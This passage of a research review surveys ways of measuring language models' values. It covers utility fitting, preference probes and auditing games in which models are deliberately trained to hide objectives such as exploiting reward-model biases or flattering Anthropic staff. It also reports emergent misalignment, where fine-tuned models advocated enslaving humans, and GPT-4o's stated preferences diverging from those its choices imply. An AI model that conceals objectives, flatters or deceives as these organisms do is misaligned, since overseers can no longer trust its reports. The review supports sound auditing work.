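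The researchers found evidence for five or six factors and kept five because they were reliable. They also removed some values to make the pattern clearer.

The bigger problem is that much of the variation between the table's rows probably came from Schwartz's own list of values. Of the 21 instructions, one told the model to be a helpful assistant, and each of the other 20 assigned it a value, such as wanting an exciting life or wanting to obey all rules and laws. Nineteen of those match the 19 values in Schwartz's refined theory, and the twentieth is animal welfare. The risk-taking factor looks like a result of these instructions. It correlates positively with self-direction (0.60) and stimulation (0.58) and negatively with security (−0.78), conformity (−0.72) and tradition (−0.57), a pattern that almost exactly matches the second axis of Schwartz's circle. A better test would vary the models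 with instructions that assign jobs, moods or audiences instead of values.

Rationality is a stronger candidate for a value missing from Schwartz's list. Its correlation with each of his ten values is below 0.5, which Ye and colleagues interpret as a divergence between models and people. The large epistemic group in *Values in the Wild* also suggests that the list is incomplete. But people care about logic and evidence too, and have ordinary words for them, so the gap in Schwartz's theory doesn't show that models have a category people lack.

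The researchers also tested how well each system fits the scores. On a common index where 1 is a perfect fit, their five factors scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 for Schwartz's four broad groups and 0.23 for his ten values. Psychologists usually want at least 0.90, so none fits well. On a second index, which measures error, the five factors did slightly worse than either version of Schwartz's theory. The comparison also favoured the five factors, because the researchers had built them from the other half of the same scores.

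### Models on human axes

Other researchers start with human categories and score models on them. *Do LLMs Have Values?* put 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, to 106 models in 625 contexts. The researchers marked each question as counting for or against one or more of Schwartz's ten values, so a model's answers produced ten scores. They also scored about 95,000 human respondents on the same ten values.

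Most models were far from the average person. The 12 leading models that the study classes as closed-source had an average distance of 0.98 from the human mean, compared with 0.53 for people. Nine of the 12 were closest to a type of respondent that scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction and makes up about a tenth of the human sample. The study concludes that models have a narrow set of values of their own rather than reproducing the diversity of human values.

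A model can have an unusual position on this map, but the map can't reveal a value outside its categories. As with the moral foundations, a concern that isn't on the list, such as not wasting people's time, could only show up under another category, perhaps as a slightly higher score for achievement. The study acknowledges that scales designed for people may miss features of non-human values, and recommends developing methods that work from models' internal representations.

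Kang, Wang and colleagues investigated how values affect one another in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025). They took 17 values from a collection of psychological questionnaires, including resilience, social cynicism and uncertainty avoidance. They then varied the answers of two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B, by giving them 100 invented identities and by turning up features from sparse autoencoders. An algorithm used the resulting scores to draw a graph with arrows between values. It first linked every pair, then removed a link if the correlation disappeared when other values were held constant. For example, it would remove the link between resilience and breadth of interest if they rose together only because positive coping raised both.

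The graphs had some predictive power. When the researchers used a feature to change one value in Llama3-8B, the values that the graph placed downstream changed 74% of the time, and the rest changed 46%. For Gemma-2B with invented identities, the figures were closer, at 69% and 56%. A reference graph based on Schwartz's theory predicted these changes less well, and Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' values are structured differently from those in human theories. But GPT-4o drew the reference graph, so giving the same questionnaires to people would have been a more direct comparison.

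The algorithm started with a fixed list of 17 values, so it could discover new links between them but not new values. It also assumes that the list includes every common cause. If an unlisted concern, such as avoiding offence, affected both resilience and social cynicism, the graph would probably show a false direct link between the two.

### When the same score means something else

Putting people and models on the same axes assumes that their answers measure the same thing. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers shouldn't assume this. They compare giving a model a human test to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead.

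The property they want researchers to check is called measurement invariance. A test has it for people and models if a person and a model with the same level of a trait are equally likely to give each answer. In a simple version, the answer to one question is

x = α + λξ + ε

Here ξ is the trait, λ is the question's loading on it, α is the typical answer when the trait is at 0, and ε is noise. Suppose a question about fairness has α = 3 and λ = 1 for people, but α = 4 and λ = 0 for models. An answer of 4 then suggests that a person is fairer than average, but it gives no information about a model's fairness, because every model answers about 4 however fair it is.

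Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard 60-question personality test 100 times. One question, meant to measure open-mindedness, asks whether the respondent is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait accounted for about 36% of the variation in the answers. For GPT-4 the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variation, and the question was almost as closely related to neuroticism. The researchers had to leave out 18 of the 60 questions because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way every time.

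This is less damaging than it sounds, because the 470 people had different personalities, while the 100 runs of GPT-4 differed only by chance. If one person took the test 100 times, the loadings would probably be low as well. The researchers concede that treating one model as a population is disputable. But they report that experiments that gave the model different personas also found no invariance, and they cite a 2026 study in which tests of sexism, racism and morality didn't transfer to language models.

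They also warn that a humanlike average is easy to produce. A personality test might measure extraversion by asking whether someone is outgoing and whether they are quiet, and score the second question in reverse. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything would score 4 and 2, which average 3. In one human sample, the averages for the five personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so this model would look normal.

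Models learned from human writing, so they have probably learned human categories too. There is some evidence for this. In the data from Ye and colleagues, self-competence correlated with Schwartz's achievement value at 0.66, and social responsibility correlated with his benevolence value at 0.65. Han and colleagues' value vectors also roughly reproduced Schwartz's circle of values. And current models could hardly discuss fairness as well as they do without some grasp of the concept.

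But measurement invariance depends on what determines the answers. A model may understand "inventive" and still choose its answer by working out what a helpful assistant would say. In that case it shares our category, but the test doesn't measure how inventive it is. Sühr and colleagues expect some model traits to overlap with human ones and others to be entirely new, and they want researchers to find out which are which before comparing scores.

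### Words for concepts that people don't have

Researchers might first notice an unnamed value category when the named ones fail to predict a model's choices. Suppose they have scored a model on every human value they can think of and still can't predict which of two apologies it will prefer. If it makes the same choice every time, something they have no word for is guiding that choice.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing new words for models' concepts. They start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, so even a concept that looks familiar may not match ours. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a unit in a network, later known as the "sentiment neuron", that tracked whether text was positive or negative. A new word would have reminded researchers that the network's concept might differ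 from ours in ways they hadn't yet discovered.

They respond to several objections. One is that models will come to share our concepts as they improve. They reply that the gap between human and model concepts may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but will widen as machines surpass us. Another objection is that a long enough description in ordinary words can express any concept. They accept that this may be true, but compare it to describing a house every time you want to mention one. A short word is also easier to combine with others.

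The researchers create a word by adding it to a model's vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent it. Each training example contains a request that uses the word, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. The word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones.

Researchers tried this with Google's Gemma, and two of the new words conveyed human wishes to the model. One made it much better at writing answers of a requested length, and the other made its answers more varied. Without the second word, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number. With the word in the prompt, its guesses were much more varied.

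The third word was meant to convey a concept from the model to people. The researchers had Gemma answer each question several times and score its own answers, then trained a word on the difference between the highest and lowest scores. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for the opposite, it refused, as though the recipe were dangerous. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, so the word seems to have captured part of the model's own standard. The word had a modest effect on Gemma's scores, which averaged 3.8 and 3.2 on a scale where it usually gave a 4. The researchers had asked Gemma to judge quality, so the word may mean little more than Gemma's version of "good".

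A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models can explain such words. The researchers trained seven words into a newer version of Gemma and asked the model what each one meant. They then replaced each word with Gemma's description and checked whether the answers changed in the same way. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples, and the descriptions closed 83%.

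The average hides some failures. One word stood for heavy use of "like" and reproduced the habit fully, but Gemma's description of it closed only 32% of the gap, so a model can use a category that it can't describe well. Another word stood for incorrect answers, but one of Gemma's descriptions defined it as incomplete or meaningless ones. A description tested for this word closed 127% of the gap, making the answers even worse than the word did. A description can therefore pass the test by having a similar effect, even if it has a somewhat different meaning.

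Gemma also offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that stood for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it works as a word for brevity between models but not between people. This is a concern for the studies that used language models to label values, because a model that can use "lack" to mean brevity might also use "clarity" or "respect" in a sense slightly different from ours.

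### The precedent from chess

Chess players have already learned concepts from a machine. As Hewitt and colleagues recount, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) searched inside AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any person, for concepts that were new to people but teachable. They then taught them to four grandmasters who had all won world championship titles. The choice of pupils mattered because people can only learn a concept that lies just beyond what they already know.

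Chess made this much easier to check. A player who has learned one of AlphaZero's concepts should find the moves AlphaZero would play in new positions, and anyone can play out those moves to see whether they win. If the concept had been a meaningless quirk, learning it wouldn't have helped anyone win.

Researchers could borrow the teaching method from chess. They could show people pairs of answers that differ in some unnamed respect, tell them which answer in each pair the model prefers, and test whether they can predict its preferences in new cases. People who can do this have learned the category. But people could also learn to predict Gemma's preference for effusive recipes, and researchers would have no outcome like checkmate to determine whether that preference is a value or only a habit of style.

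## Can a model's choices show which internal representations matter to it?

Researchers can take the labels for a probe from the model's own choices instead of from a moral theory. If a model consistently chooses some tasks over others, researchers can train a probe to detect what its activations have in common when it reads the tasks it favours. This starts the search closer to valuing, because researchers first observe what the model chooses and then examine its activations.

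### From choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected choices from 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid strike. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order.

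They then converted the choices into utilities, which are numbers for how strongly the model favours each outcome. A model doesn't always answer the same way, so each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, for example, and Φ(1) is 84%.

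Suppose there are three outcomes, a fall in poverty, a kayak and a coffee mug, and each has a variance of 0.5, so the square root of the sum of any two variances is 1. The model picks the fall in poverty over the kayak 84% of the time and the kayak over the mug 69% of the time. The gaps in utility are then 1 and 0.5. If we set the mug at 0, the kayak is at 0.5 and the fall in poverty at 1.5. From these utilities, researchers can predict that the model will pick the fall in poverty over the mug 93% of the time, and then test the prediction. If the model usually picked the mug over the fall in poverty, its choices would form a cycle, and no three utilities could reproduce them.

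Random choices would produce a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in a quarter of all triples. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1%. Utilities fitted to some of GPT-4o's choices predicted its preferred option in 92.0% of other pairs, compared with 50.3% for random answers, and the fit was generally better for more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the utilities from activations. The probes were barely better than chance in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities in one with 70 billion. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models.

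Their most striking results are exchange rates. For N units of a good, such as lives saved in one country, they fitted the curve

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Suppose the utility of N lives is a ln(N) + b, where a is 1 for both American and Japanese lives and b is 2.3 higher for Japanese ones. Ten American lives then have the same utility as one Japanese life, because ln(10) is about 2.3. GPT-4o's choices imply roughly this rate, though it may deny any such preference when asked directly. GPT-4o also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

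These choices are still answers to hypothetical questions, and the model doesn't receive what it picks. Mazeika and colleagues did find some connection between the choices and less constrained answers. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But there too, the models only said what they would choose. The ranking could also be a prediction of what most people would say, since few would rank a mug above a fall in poverty.

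### A direction for preference

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, used choices with slightly more at stake. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real chatbot requests, competition mathematics and requests for help with crimes. The researchers fitted a utility to each task, then trained a linear probe to predict it from the model's activation at the end of the prompt. They call the probe's weights the preference vector.

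The researchers wanted to know whether this vector was evaluative, meaning that it represents how favourable something is to the model in its current situation. For example, "good" is an evaluation of an ice cream, while "cold" is a description. A probe might predict utilities from descriptions alone, for instance by detecting that a task is about fraud. The researchers therefore tested whether the vector predicted preferences, whether its scores changed when the model's preferences changed, and whether steering with it changed the model's choices.

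| Result | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities of new tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Same, for topics left out of training | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| Harmful and benign tasks under an evil persona | Order reverses in one setting | Gap narrows without reversing |
| Change in choice probability from steering | 0.94 | 0.06 |

For comparison, the researchers trained another probe on a text encoder, a separate network that represents what a text is about and takes no part in the choices. This probe predicted the utilities less well than the probes trained on either model's own activations, especially on topics left out of training. The preference vector also separated true statements from false ones, although the researchers had trained it only on choices between tasks. The gap between the two groups was 1.9 times the spread within each group in Gemma and 1.27 times in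 Qwen. The vector may therefore represent something broader than liking a task, perhaps a general sense that something is good or correct. Gilg and colleagues cite earlier work by Yi-Long Lu and colleagues, who found a single axis in another Qwen model that controlled judgements of value, sentiment and truth.

For the second test, the researchers gave Gemma the persona of Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a benign one on the same topic and supplied answers that carried out the requests. Harmful exchanges scored 4.52 points below benign ones without the persona and 1.15 points above them with it. The text encoder's gap shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but didn't reverse, so it is harder to explain Gemma's reversal by the words of the conversation alone.

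This clean reversal appeared only in Gemma and only when the researchers read the score after the supplied answer. When they read it after the request, or used Qwen, the gap narrowed towards zero. The encoder isn't purely descriptive either, since its scores for true and false statements reversed when a prompt told the model to lie.

Some smaller changes give more consistent support. Adding "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" changed the probe's scores for tasks about cheese in line with the models' choices, with a correlation of about 0.95. In another experiment, the researchers changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to give the character an interest or a dislike. Out of 50 tasks, the one that matched the edited sentence had the largest change in score in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

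In the steering test, researchers added the preference vector to the model's activations on the words of one task and subtracted it from those on the words of the other. When the vector was 6% as long as the average activation, Gemma's probability of choosing a task rose from about 0.01 when they steered against it to 0.99 when they steered towards it. A random direction had no effect. The same method barely affected Qwen's choices, even though the probe had predicted them better than Gemma's, but the Qwen pilot used only ten pairs of tasks. A direction can apparently predict a model's preferences well without giving researchers much control over them.

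However, when Gilg and colleagues deleted the preference vector from Gemma's activations, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same. Deleting random directions changed more of them, leaving 75% to 96% the same. They suggest that removing the vector has little effect because the computation is spread over many directions. The vector is therefore useful for reading Gemma's preferences and powerful for altering them, but Gemma can choose without it.

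### Menus and scales

A set of tasks replaces the list of moral categories, but people still decide which tasks to include. If none of the 6,000 tasks involves finding someone who is hiding from a former partner, the utilities can't show that the model would refuse to help find them. The selection of tasks also affects the probe's direction. When Gilg and colleagues left out one of their five sources of tasks and fitted the probe again, the new vector's cosine similarity with the original ranged from 0.959 down to 0.705, with the lowest value when they left out a collection of everyday instructions.

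Utilities also put every good on one scale. Suppose a model accepts longer working hours for more pay but won't forge a signature for any amount. A utility can represent the trade-off between hours and pay, but no finite utility can represent the rule against forgery, because a large enough payment would outweigh it. Mazeika and colleagues accept that such duties fit their method badly, and say that utilities are necessary but not sufficient for a complete account of value.

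The outcomes also don't specify what the world is like beforehand. A model that believes cancer has already been cured may give "cancer has been cured" a low utility because it would change nothing. Two models with the same values could then give the same outcome different utilities because they hold different beliefs about the world.

### When "A" beats "B"

A choice between two options should depend on the options and not on their labels or order. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested this with investments. They asked twelve models to choose between portfolios described by an expected return and a level of risk, and to reply with a single letter. In some questions, A and B were the same portfolio. They scored the answers with

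R = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

which is 1 if the model picks each letter equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, including GPT-4o at 0.009 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet at 0.000. The most even-handed was Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.836.

Choosing the same letter between identical portfolios does no harm, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way. After correcting for position, Buchanan and Foster also found that every model ranked a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk above its rival. They conclude that position matters mainly when a model is nearly indifferent.

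Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's habit of answering "A" regardless of the order of the options as a way of expressing indifference. When they asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever came first. When they replaced the $3,000 with $1,000 or $10,000, it chose the same option in both orders. They therefore average the choices over both orders, so that a model that answers "A" both times counts as having no preference. This made the estimated utilities fit the model's choices better.

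Averaging over the two option orders can also hide a real preference. Suppose a model favours x over y by 2 in log-odds (the logarithm of one probability divided by the other), so that without any other bias it would choose x 88% of the time. Suppose it also has a bias of 8 towards the letter A. The log-odds of answering "A" are then 8 + 2 = 10 when x is option A and 8 − 2 = 6 when y is option A. The model will answer "A" more than 99% of the time in both orders, so its average rate of choosing x is about 50% and it looks indifferent.

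Buchanan and Foster avoid this in models whose internal scores they can read. They subtract one log-odds from the other and halve the result, which here gives (10 − 6) / 2 = 2, the true preference. The correction assumes the bias is the same size in both orders. It is much harder to apply to a closed model, because if 20 sampled answers are all "A", we can't tell whether the log-odds were 10 or 6.

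The strength of a preference also depended on the other options available. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than the other two in both return and risk. This shouldn't affect the odds between the original two, but it did in every model. On a scale where 1 means no change, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.122, meaning the odds changed by a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.920, a factor of about 1.2. The order of preferences was more consistent. When a model preferred a to b and b to c, it almost always preferred a to c, although Claude 4.5 Haiku did so only 86% of the time.

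These results are a reason for caution about probes trained on utilities, because a utility is supposed to measure the strength of preferences as well as their order. The results may not apply in full to models that reason before answering, since Buchanan and Foster required an immediate one-letter reply. But an option's position in the prompt can affect what a probe reads. Gilg and colleagues copied Gemma's activation at the end of one prompt into a prompt with the same tasks in the opposite order, and this reversed Gemma's choice about 84% of the time. When they copied it into a prompt with two unrelated tasks, the choice still reversed about 31% of the time. The activation therefore contained some information about which position to choose as well as which task.

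### Strength without a reason

Even a perfectly measured utility wouldn't reveal why the model favours an option. GPT-4o assigned more utility to lives in Pakistan than to lives in China, and more to lives in China than to lives in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues call this a bias, but the same ranking could also come from a wish to help poorer countries or a guess about where help is scarce.

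Moral probes and sparse autoencoders could help here, because they identify concepts, which a preference vector doesn't. To combine them, a researcher could measure how much a concept contributes to the preference score. If w holds the preference probe's weights and v is a unit direction for care, removing care from an activation h lowers the score by

(v · h) × (w · v)

Suppose a task has a care score of 5 and w · v is 0.3. Removing care then lowers the task's preference score by 1.5. If w · v were 0, removing care would have no direct effect on the preference score, no matter how accurately a probe could detect care.

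This calculation covers only one layer, and a model may use information about care in an early layer to compute a preference later. A better experiment would remove the care direction from an early layer and measure how the model's choices change. Suppose a model prefers writing a civil rejection letter to a humiliating one by 2 points of utility. If the gap falls to 0.5 without the care direction, but stays near 2 without the directions for politeness or formality, care probably accounts for most of the preference. The experiment should also remove random directions as a control, since removing them disrupted Gemma's choices more than removing the preference vector did.

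A researcher could run the same test on sparse autoencoder features without any moral labels, by turning off one feature at a time, ranking the features by how much the choices changed, and only then interpreting the top ones. This could reveal a consideration that nobody had named. The tasks would need to come in closely matched pairs, because Gemma's lowest-ranked tasks included requests about bribery, deepfakes and false health claims. A feature for the vocabulary of fraud might therefore rank highly even if Gemma avoided those tasks because of the harm.

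Gilg and colleagues wrote long business requests that contained an ethical problem, such as a finance chief tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition, and matching versions with a routine detail instead. When they steered against the preference vector on the words of the routine detail, Gemma invented ethical problems 49% of the time, compared with 2% when they steered on a neutral passage elsewhere. This shows that the vector's effect depends on which words it acts on, but not whether Gemma was responding to dishonesty, illegality or unfairness to other investors.

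In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the considerations behind a preference score in reward models, which score an assistant's answers during training. They used answers that people had labelled for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, they ran k-means on the reward model's activations to find a centre for each group of answers, such as harmful and harmless ones. They then measured the distance from a new answer's activation to each centre and took a short distance to mean that the reward relied on that quality.

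A short distance between an answer's activation and the centre for a quality is weak evidence that the reward depends on that quality. A reward model computes its score from the activation in the same way as a linear probe, so only the part of the activation along its weights affects the reward. Suppose the weights are (1, 0) and the centre for verbose answers is at (3, 4). An answer at (3, 4) is at the centre and an answer at (3, 0) is 4 away from it, but both get a reward of 3. The distances can therefore show what an answer resembles without showing which quality produced its reward. Huo and colleagues did find them useful for judging how far to trust a reward. To test whether the reward depends on a quality, they would have to change that quality in the activation and see whether the reward changed.

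### The model or the role?

Gemma's preference for harmless tasks reversed under the Damien Kross prompt, which makes it hard to say whose preference it was. Mazeika and colleagues found something similar when they had a Llama model imitate American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and at 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. It is implausible that Llama held all of these politicians' values.

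Gilg and colleagues compared the default assistant with six prompted personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil persona. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's, so a probe that only predicted the assistant's preferences should have done worse than chance on the evil persona. Instead, the assistant's probe predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.243, which is positive but weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation. Probes transferred better than the similarity of preferences would predict for all 42 ordered pairs of personas. Steering with the assistant's vector also controlled the choices of all six personas.

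The vector seems more likely to reflect a shared mechanism that Gemma uses to mark options as good, with the persona helping determine which options it marks. It is less likely to represent obedience to the persona prompt, because the researchers could steer the evil persona into choosing a benign task that it was prompted to despise.

Personas may not share preference representations in every model. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, probes for the assistant and the sadist failed to predict each other's preferences, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. Fine-tuning could have created a separate set of preferences, or Qwen's personas could already be more separate than Gemma's. Fine-tuning alone doesn't always stop probes from transferring, since a probe from Llama-3.1-8B beat the baseline on all eleven fine-tuned characters the researchers tried.

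Gilg and colleagues found no sign that one underlying agent with its own preferences plays every persona, as some people believe. When a probe made errors on a new persona, its predictions leaned towards the preferences of the persona it was trained on, and no more towards the assistant's than towards those of several other personas. An underlying agent could still exist, but only if these probes missed its preferences.

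On this evidence, Gemma's preference for harmless tasks belongs to the assistant role. The preference still matters, because most users interact with the assistant persona, and that role isn't always easy to displace. When the researchers gave Gemma the evil persona and asked what makes a meaningful life, it refused to adopt the persona until they steered it. Researchers could measure this resistance by testing how much prompting it takes to reverse each preference. There is a much stronger case for calling a preference the model's own if it survives every persona than if it disappears after one sentence about cheese.

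## Which methods find values that were deliberately trained into a model?

Nobody knows for certain what an ordinary language model values, so researchers have no known answer against which to check a method's findings. They can create one by deliberately training a value into a model, which is then called a model organism. In an auditing game, one team chooses the value and trains it in, and another team investigates the model without knowing what the value is.

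If the planted value is concern for animals, an investigator with probes for the five moral foundations might see a slightly stronger response for care, but could not tell from it that the value concerns animals. An investigator who already suspected this could easily build a probe for it. A sparse autoencoder might produce a feature for livestock even if the investigator had no such suspicion, but the investigator would have to notice it among hundreds of features for grammar and chat formatting.

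### The game with 52 biases

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit a reward model's biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams detected the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) report in *Diff Mining* that there were 52 biases and that tens of researcher-hours weren't enough for every team to succeed.

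Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, report that teams identified the objective partly by using sparse autoencoders to inspect which features were active. But the teams had several techniques, and four teams are too few to show how much each technique contributed. The same people also can't repeat the game, because they already know the answer.

Researchers can restart an AI agent from scratch as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that replayed the game by chatting with the model, searching its training data and using interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability and the training data search were both key to winning. However, Anthropic had also used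 this game to develop the agent, so these success rates may be too high.

Searching the training data gives a different kind of evidence from a feature, because it may find the texts that taught the model its objective. It would probably help less with a value the model learned from millions of ordinary documents.

In another test, researchers named a behaviour and asked an agent to write an evaluation for it. In 88% of runs, the evaluation distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. This suggests that much of the difficulty is in thinking of the right hypothesis, although the result isn't directly comparable to the 13% because the models and behaviours were different.

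### Fourteen hidden behaviours

To compare tools more broadly, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some resemble values, such as concern for animals, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and indignation on behalf of inanimate objects. Others are closer to bad habits, such as inventing citations. They taught each behaviour to two models through example conversations and to two more through 40,000 documents describing it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a stronger method for half of them.

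The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
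| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work only with text. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, although they were useful with some models. In one of the models trained on documents to oppose AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. After seeing features for AI governance and criticism of government, the agent questioned the model about AI policy until it showed a bias against regulating AI. But with two of the text tools, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs each on the same model.

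The sparse autoencoder's features came from 50 generic prompts, which probably limited what it could reveal. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No tool that used the model's internals helped find this behaviour. When the agent made the model write the user's next message, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent found the behaviour this way in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model was trained.

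AuditBench didn't test probes for the hidden behaviours, because an investigator would have needed to know the behaviour already to build one. The closest thing to a top-down search was steering models towards honesty, using a direction built from honest and dishonest answers. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions. So even if a direction is labelled correctly, steering with it isn't guaranteed to reveal the truth about a model.

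The agent hardly needed tools to find some behaviours. For example, it found the concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs just by chatting. Looking inside a model matters more when a value rarely affects ordinary conversation, but that is also when generic prompts are least likely to activate the relevant features.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

An investigator who also has the model from before the value was planted can look for what changed. Kocher and colleagues do this without examining activations. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. For each token v, they calculate

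Δ(v) = score after training − score before training

One method compares the scores a model gives to possible next words before and after extra training. Suppose the score for "cake" after a passage about tax law rises from 1.0 to 1.8. The model still won't write "cake" there, but if that word is among the largest increases in thousands of unrelated passages, the extra training was probably about baking. In a model with planted biases, this method found words related to more than a third of the biases without using any information about what they were. It also outperformed a method based on average differences in activations.

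How well a method works depends on how the value was trained in. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested another comparison method on AuditBench. The method did much better than earlier ones on models trained on documents, but stayed near the baseline on models trained on example conversations.

Sparse autoencoders can identify a trained-in objective very clearly when researchers choose the right texts to compare. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted three objectives, one of which was to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the part of the model's activations that a dictionary from other models couldn't explain, and found features whose strongest examples named the dessert. But they ranked the features by comparing texts that displayed the objective with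 texts that didn't, which an investigator who didn't know the objective couldn't have done.

Someone who already suspects a particular behaviour can test for it without interpretability tools. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) does this by training 3% to 25% of a model's parameters to produce the behaviour. Models that already have the hidden tendency respond differently from models that don't. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model.

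### A character that nobody chose

Researchers in an auditing game know what they trained a model to do, but may not know everything it learned. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) showed this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws. The model began to advocate enslaving humans and give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*).

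Nobody had chosen the model's new character, so finding it is a useful test of discovery. Wang and colleagues found the "toxic persona" feature, described earlier, by comparing GPT-4o before and after similar training. The increase in the feature's activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one, and the most relevant features needed only a single prompt to do this. The feature also became more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, even though that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

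The dictionary also helped to distinguish kinds of bad character. Turning up the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal actions without making it less accurate, while turning up a feature for sarcasm and satire did reduce its accuracy. Compared with models trained on subtly wrong advice, models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers and showed more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction.

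OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features that had become less active after the bad training. The feature whose activity fell most responded to explanatory writing and to the marker that begins each of the assistant's messages. Increasing its activity again reduced misaligned answers to below 1% in every misaligned model. So the training had both weakened the model's usual role and strengthened a malicious one. None of the moral theories in this area has a category for what this feature represents, which is sounding like a helpful explainer.

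These successes came under favourable conditions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they already knew about the bad behaviour, had prompts that produced it and were comparing models that differed by only a brief period of training. The malicious character was also probably one of the largest changes in the model.

### Recognising the right feature

Vetter and colleagues repeated the search in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They trained one version of each model on harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice from the same field. They compared the two versions to exclude changes that came only from the subject matter. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% for those trained on good advice.

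The researchers then examined the 200 features that had increased most for each field. Most were unrelated to alignment and were about prompt structure, particular tokens or conversation format. They selected about 30 candidates per model by hand, giving priority to features related to jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's restrictions), toxicity, manipulation and sarcasm. About 20% of the candidates caused misalignment when turned up. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, more often than the harmful training had.

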